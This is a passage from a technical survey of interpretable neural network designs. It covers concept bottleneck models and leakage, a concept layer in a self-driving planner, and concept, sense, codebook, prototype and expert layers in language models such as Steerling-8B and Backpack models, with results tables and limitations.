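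Links between concepts might also have created a new way for leakage to occur. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested this by shuffling the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if nothing leaks (10% on an image dataset with ten classes and 1% on one with a hundred). Its model of dependence between concepts showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" model, which uses no human concept labels, leaked strongly because its final layer inferred the class from small differences in the concept activations.

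Espinosa Zarlenga would accept some leakage and control its effects by training models to predict well when a person has set every concept to its true value. The extra information can then fill gaps in the list of concepts without undoing the person's corrections. One objection is that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. This reply is less convincing for a strict yes-or-no bottleneck, whose predictions may be poor but follow entirely from the concepts shown.

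### Concepts from a model that has already learned the task

Lists of concepts can be wrong as well as incomplete. De Santis and colleagues found that language models generated concepts for photographs of skin lesions that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch". Their method, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan, starts with an ordinary image classifier and searches for concepts the classifier has already learned.

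The researchers first use a sparse autoencoder to break the classifier's activations down into features, and discard those that hardly affect the classifier's performance. For each remaining feature, they show the commercial model GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not. GPT-4.1 then writes a short name for what the first ten have in common, and is not allowed to use the name of a class. The researchers merge features whose names mean nearly the same thing. This left 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in a thousand classes.

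Because a feature's name is only a guess about what the feature responds to, the researchers train a new concept layer instead of using the autoencoder's features as the bottleneck. To create the training data, GPT-4.1 labels up to 1,000 images per concept, shown in grids of 25, for whether the named concept is present. The original network beneath the new layer stays unchanged. The researchers then train a linear final layer to predict the class from the concept scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero.

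Since using more concepts allows more leakage, a fair comparison has to hold the number of concepts used constant. De Santis and colleagues multiply each concept's score by its weight, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest contributions are needed to reach 95% of the total. If the contributions are 50, 30, 16, 3 and 1, the count is three. MIT News' *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions*, which announced the work in March 2026, describes a limit of five concepts per prediction. In the paper, five is the average count, so some predictions use more, and the count leaves out smaller contributions that can total up to 5%.

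At an average of five concepts, the accuracies were as follows:

| Images | Original network | MIT method | Best earlier concept model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 76.7% | 73.7% | 69.1% |
| Skin lesions | 79.4% | 72.8% | 64.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

The method beat the earlier concept models on all three datasets but was between 3 and 6.6 points behind the original networks. Its explanations can help locate mistakes. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed basal cell carcinoma, mainly because it gave a high score to "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that concept's contribution to zero corrected the diagnosis.

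To measure leakage, De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure on bird images using meaningless concept names such as "bird pizza". Real concepts gave better accuracy than meaningless ones when predictions used three to five concepts on average, but about the same accuracy at ten or more. Even with few concepts, models built on random words scored far above chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it. An earlier method did much worse on this test. It labelled each concept only on images of the classes the concept was meant for, so learning a concept was nearly the same as learning the class. With one or two concepts per prediction, random words came close to the original network's accuracy.

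The labels are another weak point. When De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with human labels for bird attributes, the two agreed 69% of the time for grids of images and 74% for single images. Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels, which non-experts supplied. Labelling ImageNet one image at a time would have raised the cost from $370 to $9,250. Although anyone can inspect the step from concepts to classes, the step from pixels to concepts remains opaque, so a high score for "yellow legs" could still come from something else in the picture.

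### A concept layer in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional have added a concept layer to a self-driving car's planner, a neural network that takes in data from cameras and laser sensors, summarises the scene and chooses a path for the car. They published this design, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in September 2026.

MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes CW-Net, a module that the researchers inserted into the middle of an existing planner. The module converts the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", which the final part of the planner must use when choosing the car's next action. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled driving scenes and also trained it to imitate the original planner's decisions.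 In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), Momchil Tomov of Motional, a senior author of the research, reports that driving performance was within 1% of that of leading planners.

The team first tried it on a private track with a safety driver. The car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. When the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when there was no such vehicle. That error led the researchers to the fault in the planner.

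In another test the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the score for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more cautious. Later analysis showed that the car's sensors had detected the cyclist, but this experimental planner was not set up to use that information. A separate emergency system had applied the brakes. Someone watching only the car's movements would have had good reason to trust the planner.

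Two online studies tested whether such explanations help people more generally. One involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and the other analysed 99 people who had passed attention checks, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using recordings made on public roads while a person drove the car. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the explanations, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement significant but does not give its size. The studies measured prediction, so they don't show whether a driver would understand a warning in time to act on it or whether the system would prevent crashes.

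Eoin Kenny, the lead author, describes CW-Net as "causally faithful" because the planner's decision depends on the concepts it displays. This means the scores affect the driving, but it does not rule out leakage. Training the module to imitate the original planner rewards it for preserving whatever information the planner used, and the concept scores can carry some of that information in addition to, or instead of, the concepts they are named for. The scores can also be wrong, as with the stopped vehicle that was not there. According to The Rundown, the researchers call the system a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of situations, and report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display.

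## Concept layers in large language models

A concept bottleneck works best when a short list of concepts contains nearly all the information needed for the prediction. A radiologist can write such a list for a knee X-ray, but nobody can do so for the next word of an arbitrary text. Suppose a language model had to predict every token from four concepts: world news, sport, business and technology. A high score for sport would make "goal" more likely than "shares", but it wouldn't help the model choose between "goal", "the" and a comma. The model would also need information about grammar, spelling and the name of the person mentioned two sentences ago.

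Designers therefore add a side channel for information the concepts don't capture, as they do in image models when the concept list is incomplete. In a language model, this channel has to carry much more than in a bird classifier, where it only fills gaps, so the model may learn to send everything through it. The concept scores can then be accurate but have almost no effect on the text.

### Keeping concepts out of the side channel

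Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this with a design called CB-LLM. They took Llama 3 8B, a pretrained model from Meta, and put two layers side by side after its last transformer layer. One has a unit for each concept, and the other has unnamed units. A final linear layer computes every logit from both. During training, a small classifier tries to guess the concept from the unnamed units alone, while the training program adjusts those units so that the classifier can do no better than spread its guesses evenly. The total loss is

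concept loss + token loss + classifier loss + evenness loss + λ × weight penalty

where the last term keeps most of the weights from concepts to tokens small. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier once training ends.

To test steering, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They also measured how natural the text was by its perplexity under the original Llama model (lower is better).

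| Texts | Concepts | Steering success | Success without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 82% | 57% | 116 | 85 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 95% | 69% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 4 | 85% | 52% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 14 | 76% | 21% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The encyclopedia row shows why the adversarial part matters. Without it, the concept units still identified a text's topic 99.3% of the time, but setting them changed the output's topic in only about a fifth of cases. Sun and colleagues consider the differences in perplexity harmless because text that isn't fluent can score around 500. However, perplexity roughly doubled on Yelp reviews.

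The same group built text classifiers with no side channel. Each used between 208 and 476 concepts, which ChatGPT proposed. Their accuracy was within about half a percentage point of that of ordinary fine-tuned networks. But one training step sets a concept's score to zero on every text outside the class it was written for, so the scores partly encode the answer. Without that step, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 93.1% instead of 98.1%.

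In text generation, CB-LLM's concepts were just each dataset's category labels. *Concept Layers* (2025) objects that the design is still specific to one task at a time.

In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta used concepts to make pretraining more efficient. They started with a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. At each token of the training text, they multiplied each autoencoder feature's value by the gradient of GPT-2's loss. The product estimates how much the feature matters for the next token, and they kept the features with the highest scores. Their new model, CoCoMix, learns to predict these features partway through its layers. It compresses the predictions into one vector and inserts it after the token's vector, so the later layers process token 1, concept 1, token 2, concept 2 and so on.

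With 1.38 billion parameters, CoCoMix matched an ordinary model while training on 21.5% fewer tokens. The saving in computation is smaller, because the inserted vectors make the sequence twice as long for the later layers. In a shorter run at the same size, its average accuracy on five reasoning tasks was 49.7%, compared with 48.7% for the ordinary model. A user can change the predicted features to steer the text, but the ordinary token vectors continue alongside them unconstrained. Gao and colleagues therefore count CoCoMix among the designs that give up some faithfulness for performance.

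### A list of 33,000 concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, learned a much larger set of named concepts from the start of pretraining. The company released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report in June.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Madsen and colleagues built a labelling system called Atlas. It split 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, into 44 million chunks of roughly a paragraph each. Mistral Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases describing features such as its subject, purpose and tone. This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms, which Atlas grouped by meaning into 80,000 clusters. For example, "missing pet" and "missing dog" went into the same cluster. Atlas then dropped about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had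 Mistral Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.

The final vocabulary has 33,732 labels. Nearly all are topics, but about 130 cover tone, references to demographic groups and matters relevant to alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the labels and applied them to the whole corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The smaller model's labels, which Steerling learns from, were less precise than the original tags. Mistral Small also rated both sets on a scale where 5 means central to the text, 3 moderately present and 2 weakly present. The original tags averaged 3.62 and the smaller model's labels 2.94. People's ratings of matching samples from the pipeline were about 0.4 points higher.

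A fluent name can also disguise a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues ran a study with human annotators. Nine annotators divided 100 concepts among them, so that typically three people judged each one. They saw only the words that were unusually common in text carrying the concept's label, wrote their own name for the list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They found a clear concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and noise in 17%. Eight annotators then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing who or what had written them:

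| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

Atlas therefore names word lists at least as well as people do, though in about one case in six the list made no sense to the person reading it. The study tested the names against labelled text and did not examine what Steerling learned to represent under those names.

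### How the layer splits a logit

Steerling uses a method that Guide Labs calls causal diffusion, and it does not write strictly from left to right. In training, the model learns to restore a random share of the tokens, which are hidden behind a blank marker. The text is divided into blocks of 64 tokens, and each position can draw on its whole block and all earlier blocks, but not on later ones. When the model writes, it can therefore reuse the stored keys and values of finished blocks instead of computing them again.

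The blanks also help measure what an input word contributed. Replacing a word with zeros gives most models an input unlike anything in their training, so the change in output is hard to interpret. Steerling's training included many blanks, so a blank is a sensible stand-in for a missing word.

The concept layer comes after the last transformer layer. It splits the running vector h into three parts:

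h = k + u + r

k = Σ aᵢKᵢ, u = Σ bⱼUⱼ, r = h − k − u

Here aᵢ is the activation of known concept i, a number between 0 and 1, and Kᵢ is a vector learned for that concept. The b's and U's do the same for roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, which have no labels in training. The residual r is whatever remains. In the finished model, each token uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. The next step multiplies the vector by W, the weights for each candidate token y, so the logit splits too:

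logit of y = Σ aᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ bⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + r·W_y

In an invented example, the model is completing "After the match, the fans left the", and two of the candidates are "stadium" and "theatre":

| Part of the sum | "stadium" | "theatre" |
|---|---|---|
| Football (activation 0.9) | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |
| Public buildings (activation 0.5) | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 |
| Other known concepts | 0.3 | 0.4 |
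| Unknown concepts | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Residual | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| **Logit** | **10.0** | **8.5** |

"Stadium" leads by 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times as probable as "theatre". If a user sets football to zero and leaves the other rows alone, "stadium" drops to 7.3 and "theatre" rises to 9.4, because football had been lowering the score for "theatre". Madsen and colleagues saw this problem when they subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing and unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. Their suppression rule therefore lowers the scores of only the tokens that a concept favours. Under this rule, "theatre" would stay at 8.5 and become about 3.3 times as probable as "stadium". Steerling also pushes the running vector away from the concept in earlier layers, which can change every other row of the table.

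The split is exact by definition. Since r is whatever k and u leave over, the parts would add up to h even if the concept activations were random numbers. The sum is informative only if training ties the activations to their labels and keeps the residual small. The loss has terms for both:

total loss = token loss + λ₁ × concept loss + λ₂ × reconstruction loss + λ₃ × independence loss

Each label applies to a whole chunk rather than to a particular token, so the concept loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once in the chunk. This is 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…, where a₁, a₂… are the concept's activations at the chunk's hidden tokens. If two hidden tokens have activations of 0.5 and 0.2 for football, the chunk's score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match what is left of h after subtracting the labelled concepts, which shrinks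 the residual. The independence loss penalises correlation between k and u, so that u does not repeat what k contains.

The training program also randomly drops some of the residual, so the model cannot depend on it too heavily. To limit leakage, it replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labelled ones for much of pretraining, always at first and later half the time. It phases out this replacement in the last 150 billion tokens because the model has no labels when it is in use.

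### What the layer costs

To measure how a concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and causal diffusion models, each with and without the layer, at four compute budgets spanning three orders of magnitude. At each budget they tried four to six model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. A tenfold increase in computation cut the loss of the next-token models by about 13% without a concept layer and 15% with one. For the diffusion models, it cut the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

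Madsen and colleagues describe the concept layer as adding a small, fixed amount to a model's loss, regardless of scale. In their fits, the gap between models with and without the layer narrows as the models grow, but they suspect this is partly an artefact. The concept list is the same size in every model, so it affects the smallest ones heavily. It takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of ten million, compared with 4% in Steerling. The experiments are good evidence that the gap does not grow within the range they cover, but the matched pairs were all far smaller than Steerling, so a constant gap at eight billion parameters is an extrapolation. The best forecast from the small models put Steerling's loss at 2.61, and it was 2.72.

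At full size, the comparison is with models from other groups. Madsen and colleagues give each model's average score on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, along with its approximate training computation relative to Steerling's:

| Model | Training computation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 49.3 |
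| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 16× | 60.0 |

They summarise this as within about 10% of the other models on average. That is roughly right for the mean of the six, but the individual gaps vary widely. Steerling beats two of them, while LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scores ten points higher with about twice the computation. All six date from 2023 to 2025. After instruction tuning, Steerling averaged 33.6 and LLaDA 54.7 on a different set of six benchmarks.

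These gaps do not show how much the concept layer reduces performance, because the models also differ in data and training. Some of Steerling's early weaknesses came from mistakes in pretraining, which hid too many tokens in its later stages and used a corpus with little mathematics or code. Training on the final 150 billion tokens corrected much of this and raised the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 14.0% to 44.4%. An eight-billion-parameter model with the same data and training but no concept layer would give a much cleaner comparison.

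### How much the named concepts explain

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the release, reports that on average over 84% of each token's logit comes from the concept layer. The later report gives 87.6% for the finished base model. Madsen and colleagues calculate this figure by adding the sizes of the known, unknown and residual contributions and taking the share that comes from the first two. In the invented example, the known concepts contribute 4.0 to "stadium", the unknown ones 4.5 and the residual 1.5, so the measure would be 85%, although named concepts account for only 40%. A high score therefore shows that the residual is small, but a person may still be unable to read most of the prediction, because unknown concepts have to be named after training, like the features of a sparse autoencoder.

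*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the design without the residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two versions in smaller models and kept the residual because performance dropped too much without it. Deleting it from the finished Steerling, however, had only a small effect on several benchmarks, which suggests that the trained model does not depend on it much for those tasks.

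In the small-scale experiments, all four measures that Madsen and colleagues tracked improved with computation: the accuracy of concept detection, the separation of known from unknown concepts, the share of the logit outside the residual, and the fit between concepts and their names. Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that it detects concepts well. In one test, the labelling model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to a chunk, and at that rate a model that gave every concept the same tiny probability would also score about 0.002. The AUC reported by Guide Labs is more informative. It measures how well Steerling separates text that has a known concept from text that lacks it, and Steerling scores 96.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

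The separation between the known and unknown parts was less stable. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, fell to 1.55 by the end of the base model's training, and rose again to 2.86 after instruction tuning, so the two parts overlap more in the chat version than in the base model.

To check whether the model's concepts match their names, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept's vector raises most and had Mistral Small rate how well those tokens fit the name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means a partial fit and 4 a good fit with some noise. Mistral Small had also named the original clusters, so its ratings are not independent.

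Steering is a more demanding test. Madsen and colleagues added the vector for each of 72 random concepts to the running vector in the model's later layers. A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
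|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering in the finished base model | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, about a third of the concepts, generally the rarer ones, never became active however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. Pretraining had not prepared the model for steering, so they added short phases of training on it. Steering then brought out the concept more strongly than prompting the pretrained model had, but it clearly reduced quality, and the combined score was no better.

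Guide Labs made the measurements of Steerling, apart from a small comparison of several designs on a common backbone. A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, argues that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The architecture partly addresses this concern, because changing a known concept's activation while holding the other parts fixed changes the logits by a predictable amount. But as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, it does not rule out leakage. A concept called "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

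The sum also begins only after the transformer has processed the input. When a model answers "Austin" to a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a concept layer might show high scores for state capitals and Texas. It would not show whether the model first worked out the state and then its capital, or had memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the entire model is understandable, only that certain questions about its output have dependable answers. They can estimate which input words mattered, using gradients along a path from a blank to each word. They can also retrieve training passages that resemble the output, though they do not claim that those passages caused it. Neither method recovers the steps by which the ordinary transformer gets from the input to the concepts.

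## Word senses, codebooks and experts as separate parts

Steerling's named concepts required an enormous amount of labelling. Other designs use no labels. The designer chooses only the form of the parts, such as a fixed number of vectors for each word, and training determines what they contain. People then have to work out what each part does, which is worthwhile only if the part does much the same thing wherever it appears.

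### Fixed senses, weighted by context

In an ordinary transformer, the vector at a word depends on everything before it. Someone who wants to weaken the link between "CEO" and "he" has no single place to do so, because a change that works in one sentence may do something else in the next. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, a paper from Stanford, gave every word in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called sense vectors. Context decides only how much of each to use:

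o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense ℓ of the j-th word so far, and αⱼₗ is its weight, which cannot be negative. The model multiplies o by an output matrix to get the logits. This step is linear, so each sense always adds the same pattern of scores across the vocabulary, scaled by its weight.

Take an invented example in which "bank" has two senses and the model is choosing between "muddy" and "closed":

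| | "muddy" | "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| River sense | 4 | 0 |
| Money sense | −1 | 5 |
| "The river bank was" (weights 0.8 and 0.1) | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| "The savings bank was" (weights 0.1 and 0.8) | −0.4 | 4.0 |

The other words in the sentence also contribute. An ordinary transformer computes the weights from the whole text, so a reader can see that the river sense got a weight of 0.8 but not why it got that weight.

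The senses that training produces rarely match a dictionary's. One sense of "science" raises the probability of "fiction" and "denial", another of "settled", and a third of "experiments" and "rats". Senses with the same number often play similar roles across words, perhaps because a single shared network generates all the sense vectors. For example, sense 14 of a verb tends to raise the probability of the verb's objects, such as "bridges" and "rapport" for "build".

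The largest Backpack had 170 million parameters, of which 124 million belonged to the transformer that sets the weights. Hewitt and colleagues compared it with a 124-million-parameter transformer, the size of GPT-2 small, which they trained on the same data. The two had almost the same perplexity on web text (20.1 for the Backpack and 20.2 for the transformer). The Backpack was better at predicting the last word of long passages (37.5% correct against 34.9%) but worse on a grammar test (76.3% against 81.9%). It needed the extra parameters to get these results, and it took longer to train. A Backpack also needs several senses per word to perform well. In smaller models trained on a shorter schedule, perplexity improved from 38.6 with one sense to 26.0 with sixteen.

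Using a weighted sum of fixed vectors limits what context can do. Context cannot change the proportions within a sense, so the money sense always adds five points to "closed" for each point it takes from "muddy". Context cannot reverse a sense either, because no weight is negative. Two words together cannot produce a sense vector that neither has alone, so "hot dog" can lead to "mustard" only if the senses of "hot", "dog" and the words around them already favour it. Adding senses together can sometimes make up for this last limit. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Backpack could use a sense of "capital" that favours all capitals and a sense of "Dallas" that favours Texan places, and both would raise the score of "Austin".

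Hewitt and colleagues answer the common objection that such a sum could not handle negation by arguing that a network that recognises a "not" can shift the weights to other senses, provided the text contains suitable ones. They do not know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. With enough independent sense vectors, they note, a sufficiently complex weighting network could use the senses as arbitrary building blocks. It could then predict well, but the individual senses would no longer mean much.

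### Editing a sense

Because the senses are fixed, an edit carries over to every sentence. In many job titles, sense 10 held the gender stereotype. Hewitt and colleagues measured the bias on prompts such as "My CEO said that" by dividing the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, so that 1 means no bias. The Backpack's average was 4.34. Deleting sense 10 from the job title lowered it to 2.88, and choosing the best fraction to remove for each job lowered it to 2.16. Removing a "he minus she" direction from the transformer's word vectors lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. Each prompt contained a single job title. Nobody knows why the Backpack was less biased to begin with.

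People had to find the right sense by inspection in that experiment. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) automated the search. The model is given one plain statement, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis", and has to use the fact in more complicated paragraphs. Its loss on general text must hardly rise, by at most 0.001% under the strictest rule. The method trains only about ten of the 800,000 or so sense vectors, choosing those with much more weight in the statement than in ordinary text. Training moves them towards the vector of the word the model should predict. For Nauru, one of the vectors it changed belonged to the fragment "aur", because the model splits rare names into pieces.

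Six tasks covered capitals, chief executives, stereotypes, gender bias, recent events and difficult grammar. The Backpack's average success rate was 29.6% before editing. Under the strictest limit on the rise in loss, training the chosen senses added 4.8 percentage points, training all the weights added 0.3, and LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights, added 0.1. When the loss could rise by up to 0.1%, the gains were 8.6, 5.7 and 3.4 points, in the same order. Under the looser limits, the edits also damaged predictions in related texts where they should not have applied.

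The edits can also be carried over to a model without senses. Hewitt and colleagues took GPT-J, a transformer 35 times larger, and added to its output the difference between the edited and unedited Backpacks:

log p(new) = log p(GPT-J) + β × [log p(edited Backpack) − log p(original Backpack)] + a constant

Under the strictest rule, this raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for the better way of training GPT-J itself. Under the loosest rule, it raised the rate by 8.3 points, compared with 11.5 for training GPT-J directly. The small model is therefore useful for editing mainly when the large one must stay almost unchanged.

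### Activations chosen from a list

A Backpack constrains only the final sum, and the transformer that sets the weights in that sum is as hard to interpret as any other. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) constrained the layers inside the network. They gave a layer a learned list of vectors, called codes. The network compares the layer's activation vector with every code, picks the k codes closest in direction, and passes on their unweighted sum in place of the original vector.

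Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and k is 1. The activations (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.5) both become (1, 0), so later layers receive the same input for both. Because a code is either on or off, it cannot leak extra information through a slightly raised value, as the scores in a concept bottleneck do.

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to a trained transformer and fine-tuned it. The loss combined the usual token-prediction loss with a term that pulled the chosen codes towards the activations they replaced. This term did not pull the activations towards the codes, because doing so damaged the model. Picking the closest code is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so the program treated the choice as fixed and updated the chosen codes but not the others.

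The researchers first tested the method on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states, each leading to ten others. The model saw only the digits of the state numbers. Its feed-forward layers produced vectors of 128 numbers, yet the codebooks had separate codes for the 100 states and for hundreds of combinations of a state and a digit. A state's code identified it with 97.1% precision, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron. When they replaced the feed-forward codes with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that other state.

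Although this model was very readable, only 64% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 97% for the original network. Using 128 codes at a time instead of one raised the figure to 96%, but anyone reading the model then has to interpret 128 codes at each step.

Larger models had the same problem to a lesser degree. With eight codes per attention head, a 410-million-parameter model predicted 46.7% of tokens in Wikipedia text correctly, down from 50.5%. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters did equally well. Tamkin and colleagues could still use codes to steer the larger model. They looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of some text, kept those that seemed to track a topic, and switched them on while the model wrote. The share of texts mentioning football rose from 7.5% to 95%, and the share mentioning songs rose from 20% to 85%. These figures come from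 a simple word-based classifier and don't measure the quality of the writing. The model's feed-forward layers had no codebooks, so much of its computation was unchanged. Gao and colleagues call the method's behaviour at larger scales an open question.

### Prototypes tied to training examples

To find out what a code or a sense does, people look for text that activates it. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, a paper from Harvard and Guide Labs, made this link to the training text part of training itself. Their design, PRISM, changes only the output end of a transformer. It learns a bank of vectors called prototypes and compares the final running vector z with each by the cosine of the angle between them. The k prototypes with the highest positive cosines become active, and the logits split into

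logits = Σ aᵢ(W pᵢ) + W r

where aᵢ is the cosine for prototype pᵢ, W is the output matrix, and r is whatever the active prototypes leave over. Steerling splits its logits in the same way. The difference lies in two extra terms in the loss, one that pulls each prototype towards the nearest running vector in the current batch of text, and one that pulls each running vector towards its nearest prototype. Every prototype should then sit among real contexts from the training data.

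A small PRISM model trained on children's stories used 16 prototypes to predict the next word after "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". One supplied most of the support for "bit", as in "a little bit". Another supported "help", "work" and "fix". A third supported "love", "care" and "effort", and the training passages nearest to it were also about love, care and effort.

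The two extra terms raised the small model's loss only slightly, from 1.244 to 1.251, while the average closeness between a prototype and its nearest context rose from 0.18 to 0.99. In one story about a birthday cake, the prototype contributing most to "cake" favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without the extra terms, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with them. Deleting the prototypes raised the loss by 8.1. Deleting the leftover r raised it by only 0.64, but that is still about half of the model's total loss, so the prototypes alone don't fully explain its predictions.

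At 1.6 billion parameters, whether PRISM scored lower than an ordinary transformer depended on the training data. After ten billion tokens of educational web text, PRISM averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks and the transformer averaged 48.89%. On a second corpus, PRISM averaged 47.3% and the transformer 49.7%, and PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match what the transformer had reached after ten billion. PRISM's perplexity was higher in every matched comparison.

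Prototypes also give a quick way to estimate which training passages influenced an output. Each token uses only a few prototypes, so a program can store a short record for every training token to search later. On a 124-million-parameter model, searching these records was 470 times faster per query than an established method that uses the gradients of the whole network, and many of the top-ranked passages were the same. Ley and colleagues treat the established method as a reference rather than as the truth. A stronger test would remove the top passages, retrain the model and check whether the output changes, which they leave for later work.

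Suppressing prototypes reduced sexual content in one large test. Of 16,384 prototypes, 86 had vocabularies associated with such content. Subtracting their contributions lowered its average rating from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, over 50,000 pairs of texts, and left the rated quality about the same. In another test, a small program learned to reweight the active prototypes on multiple-choice questions. One question asked what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED, and the program changed the answer from "white light" to "heat" by weakening a prototype for colours and strengthening two for electricity and heat. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.7 points over four tasks, compared with 0.3 for the same procedure with a sparse autoencoder, but more than half of the gain came from ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. The prototypes are used only at the last step, so they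 don't reveal how the transformer arrived at z.

### Why ordinary experts are hard to read

Mixture-of-experts layers divide the middle of the network instead. They replace a transformer's feed-forward layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives every expert a score, keeps the k highest and converts those into weights that sum to one. If k is 2 and the highest scores are 2 and 1, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer outputs 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. Developers use this design mainly because it saves computation.

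Some experts handle a subject that people recognise. *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability* (2022) found that experts in an image classifier specialised in groups such as flowers or animals without anyone sorting the images first. But ordinary training doesn't require this. The router learns whatever division lowers the loss, and developers usually add a term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts, even if some subjects are more common than others. An expert for animals is also still a dense network whose neurons can be polysemantic.

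Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, therefore looked at the neurons inside the experts. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each amount to one layer of 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active when the router picks two experts. More neurons leave less need for superposition. To reduce the number of active neurons further, their design, MoE-X, uses experts with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a router that favors experts likely to have few active neurons. To avoid running every expert, the router estimates each expert's share of active neurons as Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of the neurons' inputs, predicted from the expert's weights. If μ/σ is −1, about 16% of the neurons should be active.

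Yang and colleagues trained models on written records of chess games because the moves determine the position on the board, so the neurons can be checked against the correct position. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron for each property of the board detects that property, averaged over many properties. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position.

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
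|---|---|---|---|
| Dense transformer | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet (better of two versions) | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |

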